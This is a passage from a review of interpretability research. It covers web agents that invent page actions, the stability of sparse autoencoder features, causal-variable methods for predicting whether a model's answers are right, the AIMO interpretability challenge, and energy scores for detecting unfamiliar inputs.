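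This is better evidence for an explanation than one fitted to a known error, because the prediction could have been wrong. The failure also plausibly originates in the training data, since a habit that is useful in code causes errors when the model applies it to prose. But the test of 180 pairs used a single passage, and the study does not estimate how often such errors occur in real documents.

### Web agents that invent page elements

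Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a failure from more realistic use. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model from the OMEGA experiments, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the available actions and instructed the model to choose one. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer, it tried to type into an unlisted search box instead of clicking the link labelled "Shop".

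The logit lens partly explained the invented actions. Before the model produced one, its later layers settled on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", which name common website elements that the page lacked. The model seemed to have applied a general strategy without checking it against the page. A probe could detect an invented action before the model had written anything. Its AUC-ROC was 0.80, meaning that it ranked a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time.

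Attempts to find the responsible parts of the model mostly failed. The best of dozens of adjustments to attention heads and other components corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Damaging single components could make the model name elements that did not exist, but the names were typically nonsense strings, unlike the plausible inventions the researchers wanted to explain.

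Patching was also difficult because it needs two runs that differ in only one respect. The researchers tried removing the chosen action from the list and running the model again. This produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and by the next step the two runs usually differed in both page and action.

Steering worked much better. Aghzal and colleagues pushed the model's activations in the direction that the probe had learned to associate with valid actions, starting as the model began to name a page element. This corrected 85.4% of invented actions but made 7.0% of valid ones invalid. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and steering would have caused about half of those that remained.

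When the list of actions was given as numbered lines instead of JSON, the same steering corrected only 58.1% of invented actions, compared with 85.4% before. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 41 invented actions in JSON and 31 in numbered lines, so they are rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The 85.4% is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength.

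The steering therefore repaired many failures without a full diagnosis, and the repair was sensitive to an unfamiliar layout. A repair also counts as a success if the new action is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task. A developer who only wanted to stop invented actions could use ordinary software to check each action against the list and prompt the model to try again.

### How far an explanation extends

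An explanation found on one input may not hold for a similar one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders (networks that imitate one of a model's computations in a more readable form). They used models from five open families and compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence. When they replaced one word with a synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20 on average, depending on the model and tool. After a full paraphrase, about 5 to 14 did.

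Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-word replacements, so a faithful explanation should sometimes change too. To separate the two effects, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the imitation can depart from the real computation anywhere in a region around a sentence's activations, chosen to include those of its paraphrases. The limit was loose for GPT-2, especially in later layers. Retraining one layer's sparse autoencoder to tighten the limit reduced it by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active, though the true number may be higher. Each guarantee also covers only one layer, and Ladner and Althoff could not yet combine them into one for the whole of GPT-2.

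These limits matter most for explanations that rest on a list of features. They matter less for the explanations in Wang et al. and Gurnee et al., which were tested by changing the model's own activations, though only on some inputs.

Failures are harder to trace in larger models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Explaining a particular failure takes much more than extracting features, and the survey lists scale and generalisability as open problems. It warns that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand their workings may widen as models grow.

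The successful cases also can't show how often a diagnosis would succeed, because researchers choose what to study. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, since these tend to have clearer mechanisms. Even so, they made little progress with probes and patching until they used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find out what to look for. Their advice is sensible for finding mechanisms, but many failures that users care about occur on tasks that models perform inconsistently. To measure a meaningful success rate, researchers would have to draw failures at random from real use, set the same limit on effort for each, and count how many they could repair without spoiling other answers.

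## Predicting from internal mechanisms how a model will behave on new inputs

Gurnee and colleagues used their knowledge of a mechanism to design inputs on which a model should fail, but people who use a model usually already have an input and want to know whether to trust the answer. Two studies from 2025 used models' internals to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. One predicted whether a large language model's individual answers would be right, and the other predicted which rule each of several hundred small models would follow. Both had some success, but they reached different conclusions about whether the features used for prediction must be ones the model relies on.

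### Finding a variable by swapping activations

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) mostly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who proved the theorem about C-RASP.) One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether a price falls within a range. Earlier research suggested that a model solves it by checking the price separately against the lower and upper bounds, then answering yes if both checks pass.

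If so, the activations should contain the result of each check. Such an intermediate quantity is a causal variable if changing it changes the answer as the task's logic says it should. To look for one, the researchers start with pairs of questions that the model answers correctly, such as these:

- Question A: does an item priced at $7.50 cost between $5 and $10? Both checks pass, so the answer is yes.
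- Question B: does an item priced at $7 cost between $2 and $6? The lower check passes but the upper one fails, so the answer is no.

They then use activation patching, running the model on A but copying in the part of B's activations that seems to hold the upper check. The answer to A should change to no. If they copy the lower check instead, the answer should still be yes, because that check passes in both questions.

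The result of a check is probably spread over many of the numbers in the model's activations. Copying all of those numbers would also bring across everything else about question B. Huang and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the activations hold the variable. If a and b are the activations from the two questions, and P keeps only the component along those directions, the altered run continues from

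a + P(b − a)

This takes the component along those directions from B and everything else from A. The method adjusts the directions, but not the model's weights, until swaps between many pairs of questions produce the answers that the proposed mechanism implies. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for each task. For PriceTag, they found the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12. If the lower check failed, the model seemed to answer no without doing the upper one.

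### Using the variable to judge an answer

Suppose we then ask the model, using an unfamiliar currency symbol, whether an item priced at £7 costs between £2 and £6. It answers no, and we want to know whether it used its usual mechanism.

In counterfactual simulation, researchers copy the upper check from this question into, say, 20 familiar questions like A, for which the right answer is yes. If the model has clearly represented the check as failed, all 20 answers should change to no. If 19 do, the model probably carried out the check properly, and the researchers predict that its answer to this question is right. If only nine do, the new symbol may have disrupted the check. The researchers test the lower check in the same way.

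Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps. Researchers train a small classifier on familiar questions to predict, from the activations along the relevant directions, whether a check passed or failed. On the new question, they look only at the classifier's confidence. They trust the model's answer if the classifier gives "failed" a probability of 97%, but doubt it if the probability is 55%, because the activations are then close to the boundary between the two results.

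Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, which learns from right and wrong answers, neither of these methods needs wrong answers. This is useful when a model rarely makes mistakes on familiar inputs. However, both methods can miss an error that still leaves a clear result. For example, if the model misread £7 as £5, it could represent the upper check as passed just as clearly.

Researchers also need to know what result to expect from a swap. Huang and colleagues infer it from either the new question or the model's answer to that question. For a task as simple as PriceTag, inferring it from the question amounts to already knowing the right answer, so a practical monitor would have to rely on the model's answer.

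### Results on five tasks

The other four tasks were to identify the name that appears only once in a short passage, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues tested two shifts for each of the five tasks. They chose shifts that reduced the model's accuracy without changing how the task should be solved.

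Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives each method's AUC-ROC for telling them apart under six of the shifts. The confidence score is based on the probability the model assigned to its own output, and its column shows the best of four versions. The ordinary probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Task and shift | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
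| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price ranges: £ instead of $ | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name that appears once: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Countries: different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

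Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable. It did well on price ranges with typos (0.870) but did worse than the confidence score on Chinese names (0.611).

Performance on familiar inputs was a poor guide to which method would work on new ones. Like the models they were meant to monitor, ordinary probes did much worse when the inputs changed. The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on familiar price ranges, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. On the task of finding the name that appears once, it fell from 0.822 to 0.444, worse than guessing, when the researchers reworded the prompt.

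In the country-naming task, the prompt gave two example cities with their countries, then asked for the country of a third city. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the confidence score and counterfactual simulation each had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. Using two examples from Suriname was more disruptive. Accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

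The advantage was weak on MMLU. On familiar questions, the confidence score did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). MMLU covers 57 subjects, and the only mechanism Huang and colleagues could specify for all of them was selecting an option by its position. A swap can show whether the model has clearly selected option C, but a model can select C just as clearly when it is wrong about international law as when it is right. This check should therefore be better at detecting confusion about the format than gaps in knowledge.

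Even a method with a good AUC-ROC may raise many false alarms in practice, because errors are rarer there than in these test sets. The model was 91% accurate on price ranges in pounds, so 1,000 answers would include about 90 wrong ones and 910 right ones. A method with an AUC-ROC of 0.856 might flag 77% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, which would be about 69 errors and 209 false alarms. This could be good enough for deciding which answers to check again, but not which to reject.

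### Later tests on code and factual questions

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to code. They asked a model whether a program was correct, then tried to predict whether the model's answer was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, they trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. Value probing had an average AUC-ROC 0.09 higher than the model's confidence and 0.04 higher than the best method that ignored causal variables.

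That advantage did not hold consistently for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, or when the benchmark changed. Campos and colleagues also found that the gain came from the directions they had located, not from the swapping, whereas swapping had worked better for Huang and colleagues. The general idea therefore has some support outside the original tasks, but it is unclear which method to use or when it will help.

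Another approach does not require specifying a mechanism. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) find the concept that the later layers most often represent just before the answer. They push the activations along or against that concept's direction, in steps of increasing size, until the answer changes. The size of the smallest push that changes the answer measures how stable the answer is.

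Wrong answers were less stable on average for all three models and all five question sets tested. For Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, the average push needed to change an answer was 0.15 times the size of the activations for right answers and 0.05 times for wrong ones. But using stability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones gave an AUC-ROC of only 0.56 to 0.75, and the experiments did not compare familiar with shifted inputs.

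Probes of a model's internals don't always outperform measures based on its output, even when the probes detect a real signal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared the two in 11 models. The probes did better on questions that exploit common misconceptions, but the two tied on standard questions.

### Bracket classifiers that learned different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tried to predict how a model would behave on unfamiliar inputs using only its activations on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The models had one to three layers and differed in their settings and random seeds.

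The training data were deliberately designed so that a model could score perfectly either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. Every string labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, like (()). Every string labelled false had unequal numbers, so it could not be correctly nested either. The new strings, such as )(, had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, so a model that counts brackets labels them true, and one that checks nesting labels them false.

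All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they behaved very differently on the new ones:

- 66 models labelled every new string true, as the counting rule requires.
- 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, which is close to the nesting rule.
- 18 labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise.
- The rest gave more mixed answers, some leaning towards counting and others towards nesting.

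The first-symbol rule would be only about 75% accurate on the familiar strings, so the 18 models must have been using something better there and fallen back on the rule when the strings changed. All of them had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a technique that keeps weights small. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through a similar stage before they learned to count.

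To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads at the end of each familiar string, where the model outputs its classification. They looked for heads that distinguished violations, the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, from other positions. In `)(()`, for example, the only violation is at the first bracket. A head qualified if it attended more to violations than to other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both, or less on at least 80% of them.

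The two main types were violation-detecting heads, which always favoured the violations, and sign-matching heads, which favoured them only if the whole string had more closing brackets than opening ones and otherwise favoured the other positions.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head labelled most new strings false, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the models that did so, 68% had a qualifying head. Having such a head therefore predicted this behavior quite reliably, but lacking one was less informative, because a model can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

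On models that Li and colleagues held out for testing, the presence of a qualifying head predicted which ones followed the nesting rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.85. A predictor using only the training settings did better, at 0.95, because depth and weight decay strongly influenced whether a model followed the rule. But when every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay was held out, the settings alone gave 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the heads gave 0.73. This comparison is more useful because it matches the situation of a developer trying a new configuration.

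### What happened when the researchers disabled the heads

If these heads carried out the nesting check, disabling them should make models worse at it. Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removes the pattern but leaves the rest of the model intact. Models with violation-detecting heads got worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, but models with sign-matching heads got better. The sign-matching heads therefore interfered with applying the rule, even though their presence indicated that a model followed it.

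This surprising result depends on how one classifies the heads. Li and colleagues found it after sorting heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as anyone making a forecast would have to, disabling attention tended to make both groups worse at the nesting rule. One reason is that 25% of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. On average, the features behind the forecast therefore helped the rule more than the original result suggests.

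The switching heads complicate causal explanations, because a correct account of what a head does on familiar inputs may be wrong on new ones. Disabling attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who ran this test only on familiar strings might conclude that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that models contain backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

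They also studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. These models generate text and are larger, with about 19 million parameters each. The training data fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules correctly move "does" in "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule wrongly moves "doesn't" instead of "does".

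In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers reliably attended to the main-clause auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 76% of these models followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 40% of the other 20. The AUC-ROC on held-out models was 0.76.

Disabling these heads had almost no effect on familiar or new sentences, with an average change of less than one percentage point on the new ones. This is a simpler example of prediction without an apparent causal role, because the result doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted the heads. But the same backup mechanisms could be hiding a real contribution.

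### Whether a predictive feature must be one the model uses

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. A feature the model doesn't use may correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs, but nothing guarantees that the correlation will hold when the inputs change. Li and colleagues argue that prediction is a worthwhile goal in its own right. They point out that geneticists have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers, although nobody thinks the hair colour causes the response. An attention pattern might similarly be a side effect of learning a rule.

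A signal inside a model can predict its behavior without causing it, just as a barometer can predict rain. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) identified a part of language models' activations that indicated whether answers were correct, but removing it changed only 1.5% of predictions. That test used very few problems, though the figure was still only 5.5% in a broader test.

A feature that correlates with a model's behavior without causing it can stop predicting that behavior when conditions change, as happened with the ordinary probes in Huang and colleagues' experiments. However, the attention heads that Li and colleagues studied kept much of their predictive value under new training settings, so a feature can be useful beyond the conditions in which researchers found it, even if its causal role is unclear.

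A causal role also doesn't guarantee that a feature will predict well. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. The model could probably compute these variables easily whether or not it made a mistake later. For the price task, a model might read the number correctly every time and still compare it with the bounds incorrectly, so the number would be essential to the answer without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

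The two studies disagree less than their arguments suggest, partly because they predict different things. Huang and colleagues examine the model's activations on a new input to predict whether its answer to that input is right. Li and colleagues examine activations only on familiar inputs to predict which rule the model will follow on new ones. A causal variable seems better suited to the first task, because a disrupted step can directly produce a wrong answer. A side effect of having learned the right rule may be enough for the second.

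Huang and colleagues' results show that the causal features they located predicted behavior better than the other features they tested, mostly in one model, but not that a feature has to be causal to predict well. An ordinary correctness probe trained on the causal variables for price ranges fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency changed, so the gain must have come partly from the method and not just from the choice of variables. The method also requires a plausible account of how the model solves the task, which nobody has for most of what people ask chatbots.

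Li and colleagues can show that a pattern predicts behaviour because they compare many similar models, but a developer of frontier models trains only a few. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that individual attention heads may matter less in larger models and that useful patterns are harder to find when nobody knows the competing rules in advance. For one large model, a causal test may be more practical than a correlation across a population, but their results are a reason to run it on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

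### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Both studies used tasks that are easy to describe. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a contest on much harder problems, drawn mainly from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems. Contestants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and have to predict whether the model would still succeed if someone altered the problem.

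The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and to keep 30 for the final test. For many problems, mathematicians wrote a template that recalculates the answer when the numbers change. In one geometry problem, for example, a triangle's three side lengths become inputs to a short program. Alterations to the problems include rewording, renamed variables, a new subject, irrelevant information, typos and expert edits. A seventh kind makes the problem unsolvable, so the model should say there is no solution.

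*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a participating team, describes how the labels work. The model must solve the original problem every time. Its success is "robust" if no kind of alteration lowers its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and "spurious" if at least one lowers it by 25 or more. The organisers leave out cases in between. The main track includes large models, and a second is limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

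Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A probe on the activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used signs of confidence while the model wrote its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's score may be too high because it comes from the best-performing layer. Ishraq and colleagues found an average of 50.1% across layers, and 55.2% when they chose the layer without using the test data. There is stronger evidence that the confidence classifier beats guessing, though its score varied by about 10 points between parts of the data.

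The organisers also showed that altering a problem could lower larger models' accuracy. On one problem, rewording reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. On others, typos reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%, and expert edits reduced GPT-OSS-120B's from 70% to 20%. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% on an unsolvable version of another problem.

These are selected examples, not average effects. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from 60% to 30% could easily be due to chance, though a fall from 100% to 10% could not. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also no longer their developers' leading models.

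### Early results from the challenge

As of early December 2026, the organisers had not published final results for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, whose website lists a workshop for 11 December. In November, Ishraq and colleagues reported scores on the two hidden validation sets, which are separate from the final test. Their method got 10 of 14 cases right in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. A baseline that always gave the same prediction for a given model, or for a given reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-120B, got 9 and 12 right.

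Ishraq and colleagues predicted robustness from difficulty, using the length of a model's solution as the measure of difficulty. They had a small model solve 497 other olympiad problems and recorded how much it wrote for each. They then trained probes to predict that length from each small model's activations as it read the problem, before it wrote anything. If the predicted length was short, they predicted that the model's success was robust. They trained the probes without robustness labels, but used labelled examples to decide that success on easier problems should count as robust.

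An advantage of one or two cases is weak evidence, because with 21 cases the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Ishraq and colleagues also set their cut-offs using each model's share of robust cases, which they worked out by submitting constant predictions to the leaderboard. In the main track, their probes applied to only 10 of the 21 cases. They could not load GPT-OSS-120B in the published test environment, so they gave its cases constant predictions.

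The method was right on 28 of 34 labelled cases for small models, compared with 24 for a method that used only the length of the problem. The idea of using difficulty came from these same cases, so the test was not independent. A model based on which words appeared in the problem ranked the cases nearly as well as the probes did (AUC-ROC 0.87 against 0.88), so the activations may have added little on these problems.

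The link between difficulty and robustness also reversed on MATH, an older benchmark, where success on easier problems was less likely to be robust (AUC-ROC 0.35). Ishraq and colleagues suspect that it reversed because a different kind of alteration decided most of the labels. Transferring problems to a new subject was usually decisive on MATH, whereas unsolvable versions mattered most on the olympiad problems, though that finding rests on only seven problems.

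This makes the labels harder to interpret. Checking premises is valuable, but it is a different ability from having a solution method that works on new versions of a problem. A model that solves every reworded version but misses an added contradiction is labeled spurious, even if its method for the original problem is sound. Golsefid similarly found models that did the arithmetic despite an impossible premise. In Ishraq and colleagues' own test, one of the contest's models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts.

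Ishraq and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3.5-4B uses the information about difficulty that their probes detect, by pushing its activations along the direction that predicts longer reasoning. This changed what the probes detected in later layers but not how much the model wrote. They tried only one layer and one size of push, so the model may use the information in some other way. Still, the best evidence so far from a contest about internal mechanisms comes from a feature that has not been shown to play a causal role.

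The contest's most serious problem is that its labels barely depend on the model. Ishraq and colleagues could compare two of the small models on the same problem in 20 pairs, and the labels agreed in all of them. A method can therefore do well by recognising fragile problems, without learning anything about how a particular model solves them. To test whether a method has learned this, the organisers would need problems that one model solves robustly and another does not. The website originally described the task as picking out the robust model from each pair.

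## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a model's activations

Contestants in the AIMO challenge must predict how a model would perform under alterations they have not seen. It should be easier to examine one input as it arrives and judge whether it differs from the model's training data. Software could do this after the model has read the input but before it answers. If the input seems unfamiliar, the software could ask the user to rephrase, pass the question to a person or attach a warning. Unlike the methods based on causal variables, this does not require knowing how the model solves the task.

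### Confidence and distance

Early scores for unfamiliarity came from research on classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier tends to give its top answer a lower probability when the input is unfamiliar, so a low top probability can be a sign of unfamiliar input. A related score is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token and highest when it spreads its probability evenly.

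Both scores take little compute, but they can flag ordinary, open-ended text as unfamiliar. Many words could plausibly follow "My favourite colour is", so the entropy is fairly high even though nothing about the sentence is unusual.

In 2018 Lee and colleagues proposed using activations instead, by measuring how far they lie from those of the training data. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is

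√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the input's activations, μ is the average over the training data, and Σ records how much the activations normally vary, separately and together. Suppose one number in the activations has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. An input that is 5 away from the average on the first number has a distance of only 0.5. An input that is 5 away on the second has a distance of 5.

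Measuring an input's distance from the average training activation works best when the training activations form a single cluster around that average. Lee and colleagues used a separate average for each of their classifier's classes. General text has no short list of classes, and a single average over Python code and Portuguese news may resemble neither.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could be a poor detector of wrong answers. In the typo experiment by Suresh and colleagues, mistyping 5% of the words in MMLU questions cost Llama 3.1 8B about 16 points of accuracy and GPT-5-thinking-nano about 5. Imagine 1,000 clean questions, 1,000 mistyped ones, and a detector that flags all the mistyped questions and no others. With the accuracies from that experiment, it would produce these results:

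| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 490 of 823 (60%) | 510 of 1,177 (43%) |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 135 of 222 (61%) | 865 of 1,778 (49%) |

This perfect typo detector would predict wrong answers with an AUC-ROC of 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for GPT-5-thinking-nano, not much better than guessing. Both models still answer most of the mistyped questions correctly, and they get some clean questions wrong because they don't know the answer.

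Detecting a problem in the input does not necessarily help a model respond correctly. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos, but its accuracy still fell.

A flag is best read as a warning that the model's benchmark score may not apply to this input. It can help someone decide which answers to check, but rejecting every flagged answer would be wasteful.

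### Measuring unfamiliarity with a sparse autoencoder

Suresh and colleagues based their own score on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If x is the model's activations for one token, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

The first line turns the activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, which makes those features inactive. The second line multiplies each strength by its feature's direction, a column of D, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. In the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, x has 4,096 numbers and z has 65,536, of which only a small share are above 0 for any one token.

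Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their approximation. The second term penalises the SAE for activating many features or activating them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The trained SAE should therefore describe the activations in its training data accurately with few features. Suresh and colleagues reasoned that unfamiliar activations would need more features, leave a larger error, or both.

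To see where the error comes from, suppose the activations have two numbers and the SAE has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) are exactly 5 times the second feature, so the error is 0. No combination of positive strengths can produce activations of (−1, 3). The closest approximation is 1.8 times the second feature, or (1.08, 1.44), and the error is 2.08² + 1.56², or about 6.8.

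The energy score combines the error with the rarity of the active features:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. Suppose the error is twice the median, and two features are active. One is rare (p = 0.01) with a strength of 1.5, and the other is common (p = 0.3) with a strength of 2. The score is

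2 + 1.5 × ln(99) + 2 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 2 + 6.9 + 1.7 = 10.6

The rare feature is weaker than the common one but contributes four times as much. Real scores reach the hundreds because many features are active at once.

The energy score's formula is loosely based on description length. An efficient code gives shorter labels to more common things, so an input with a long description is improbable under the training data. A feature active in half the training examples adds nothing to the energy score, and one active in more than half lowers it.

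One drawback is that the score can be high for inputs that are rare but familiar to the model. A clear question about the Faroe Islands might activate a feature that occurs in one training example in a thousand. That feature would add 6.9 to the score for each unit of strength, even if the model had learned plenty about the Faroe Islands.

On the other hand, the score does not depend on what any feature means, or even on which features the SAE learns. SAEs with different random starting weights usually learn different features, but Suresh and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated their experiments with three more sets of starting weights. The instability that Ladner and Althoff found in lists of top features is therefore less of a problem here.

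### Typos in simple stories

The cleanest test used the small GPT-2 that Suresh and colleagues had trained on TinyStories, which has no typos. The model reads text one character at a time, so a typo does not change how the text divides into tokens. The researchers added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitals, without changing the length of any word.

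The number of different features active in layer 6 rose almost linearly with the share of mistyped words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than in the stories without typos.

The energy score also rose, from an average of 527.9 for clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos. Text without typos but in a different style also scored higher than the clean stories, averaging 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. This order is plausible, since Shakespeare's English differs more from a simple modern story than a recent poem does.

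An average of 568.7 is only 8% above 527.9, and whether that gap is enough to tell the two groups apart depends on how much the scores vary within each. AUC-ROC accounts for this variation, so it is more informative than the averages. The table gives each score's AUC-ROC for telling mistyped stories from clean ones.

| Score | 20% of words mistyped | 80% of words mistyped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
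| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score separates mistyped stories from clean ones almost perfectly when most words have typos. When only a fifth do, a random mistyped story scores below a random clean one almost 20% of the time. The energy score is the best of the three scores in both cases, but only modestly better than the much older Mahalanobis distance.

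Suresh and colleagues also emphasise that their energy score measures something different from the older scores. On stories with 20% of words mistyped, its correlation with each of them was below 0.09 in absolute value. With 80% mistyped, its correlation was 0.43 with entropy and 0.66 with Mahalanobis distance, so the scores were much more closely related under severe shifts. A low correlation is not a merit in itself, because random numbers would have one too. It would be valuable if the energy score caught unfamiliar inputs that the older scores missed, since a combination might then do better than any of them alone.

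Using the score as an alarm requires choosing a threshold. A threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean stories catches 99.8% of stories with 80% of words mistyped and wrongly flags 2.3% of clean ones. If one story in 100 were that badly mistyped, 10,000 stories would produce about 100 correct alarms and 228 false ones. Few real inputs are so obviously damaged. Catching milder cases would require a lower threshold, which would raise more false alarms.

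These detection rates come from the toy model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score of the same kind of story rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos, but the scores of clean and mistyped stories overlapped more than in the toy model. Suresh and colleagues think this is because Llama's training data already contained many typos. If so, the overlap is partly correct, because typos are more familiar to Llama than to the toy model. The overlap also makes nearly perfect detection on the toy model weak evidence of how well the method would work on a model that people use.

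The score could also be used to choose examples for further training. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the toy model on either the 10% of mistyped stories with the highest energy scores or the 10% with the lowest. Training on the high-scoring stories reduced the final loss on new mistyped text by about 3% more than training on the low-scoring ones, and reached the same loss in two-thirds as many steps. Choosing by Mahalanobis distance gave about half that advantage, and choosing by entropy gave almost none. The gains were slight for Llama.

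### Typos in benchmark questions

Suresh and colleagues added typos only to the questions in MMLU. They left numerals alone, because a mistyped number can make a question impossible to answer, and they added no typos to the worked examples in Llama's prompt. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words had typos, and to 68.8% when 75% did.

More than half of that loss had occurred by the time 5% of words contained typos, but the number of active features in the toy model grew steadily with the number of typos. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the extra features distract the model and so lower its accuracy. Accuracy did fall as feature counts rose, but that would also happen if the typos caused each change separately. If the extra features were the main cause of the loss, a few typos should have done less damage and many typos more.

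The results on a second benchmark raise a different doubt. MMLU-CF is a version of MMLU whose builders tried to exclude contaminated questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Share of words mistyped | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5% | 15.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-CF | 75% | 7.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 75% | 13.3 points |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU-CF | 75% | 5.8 points |

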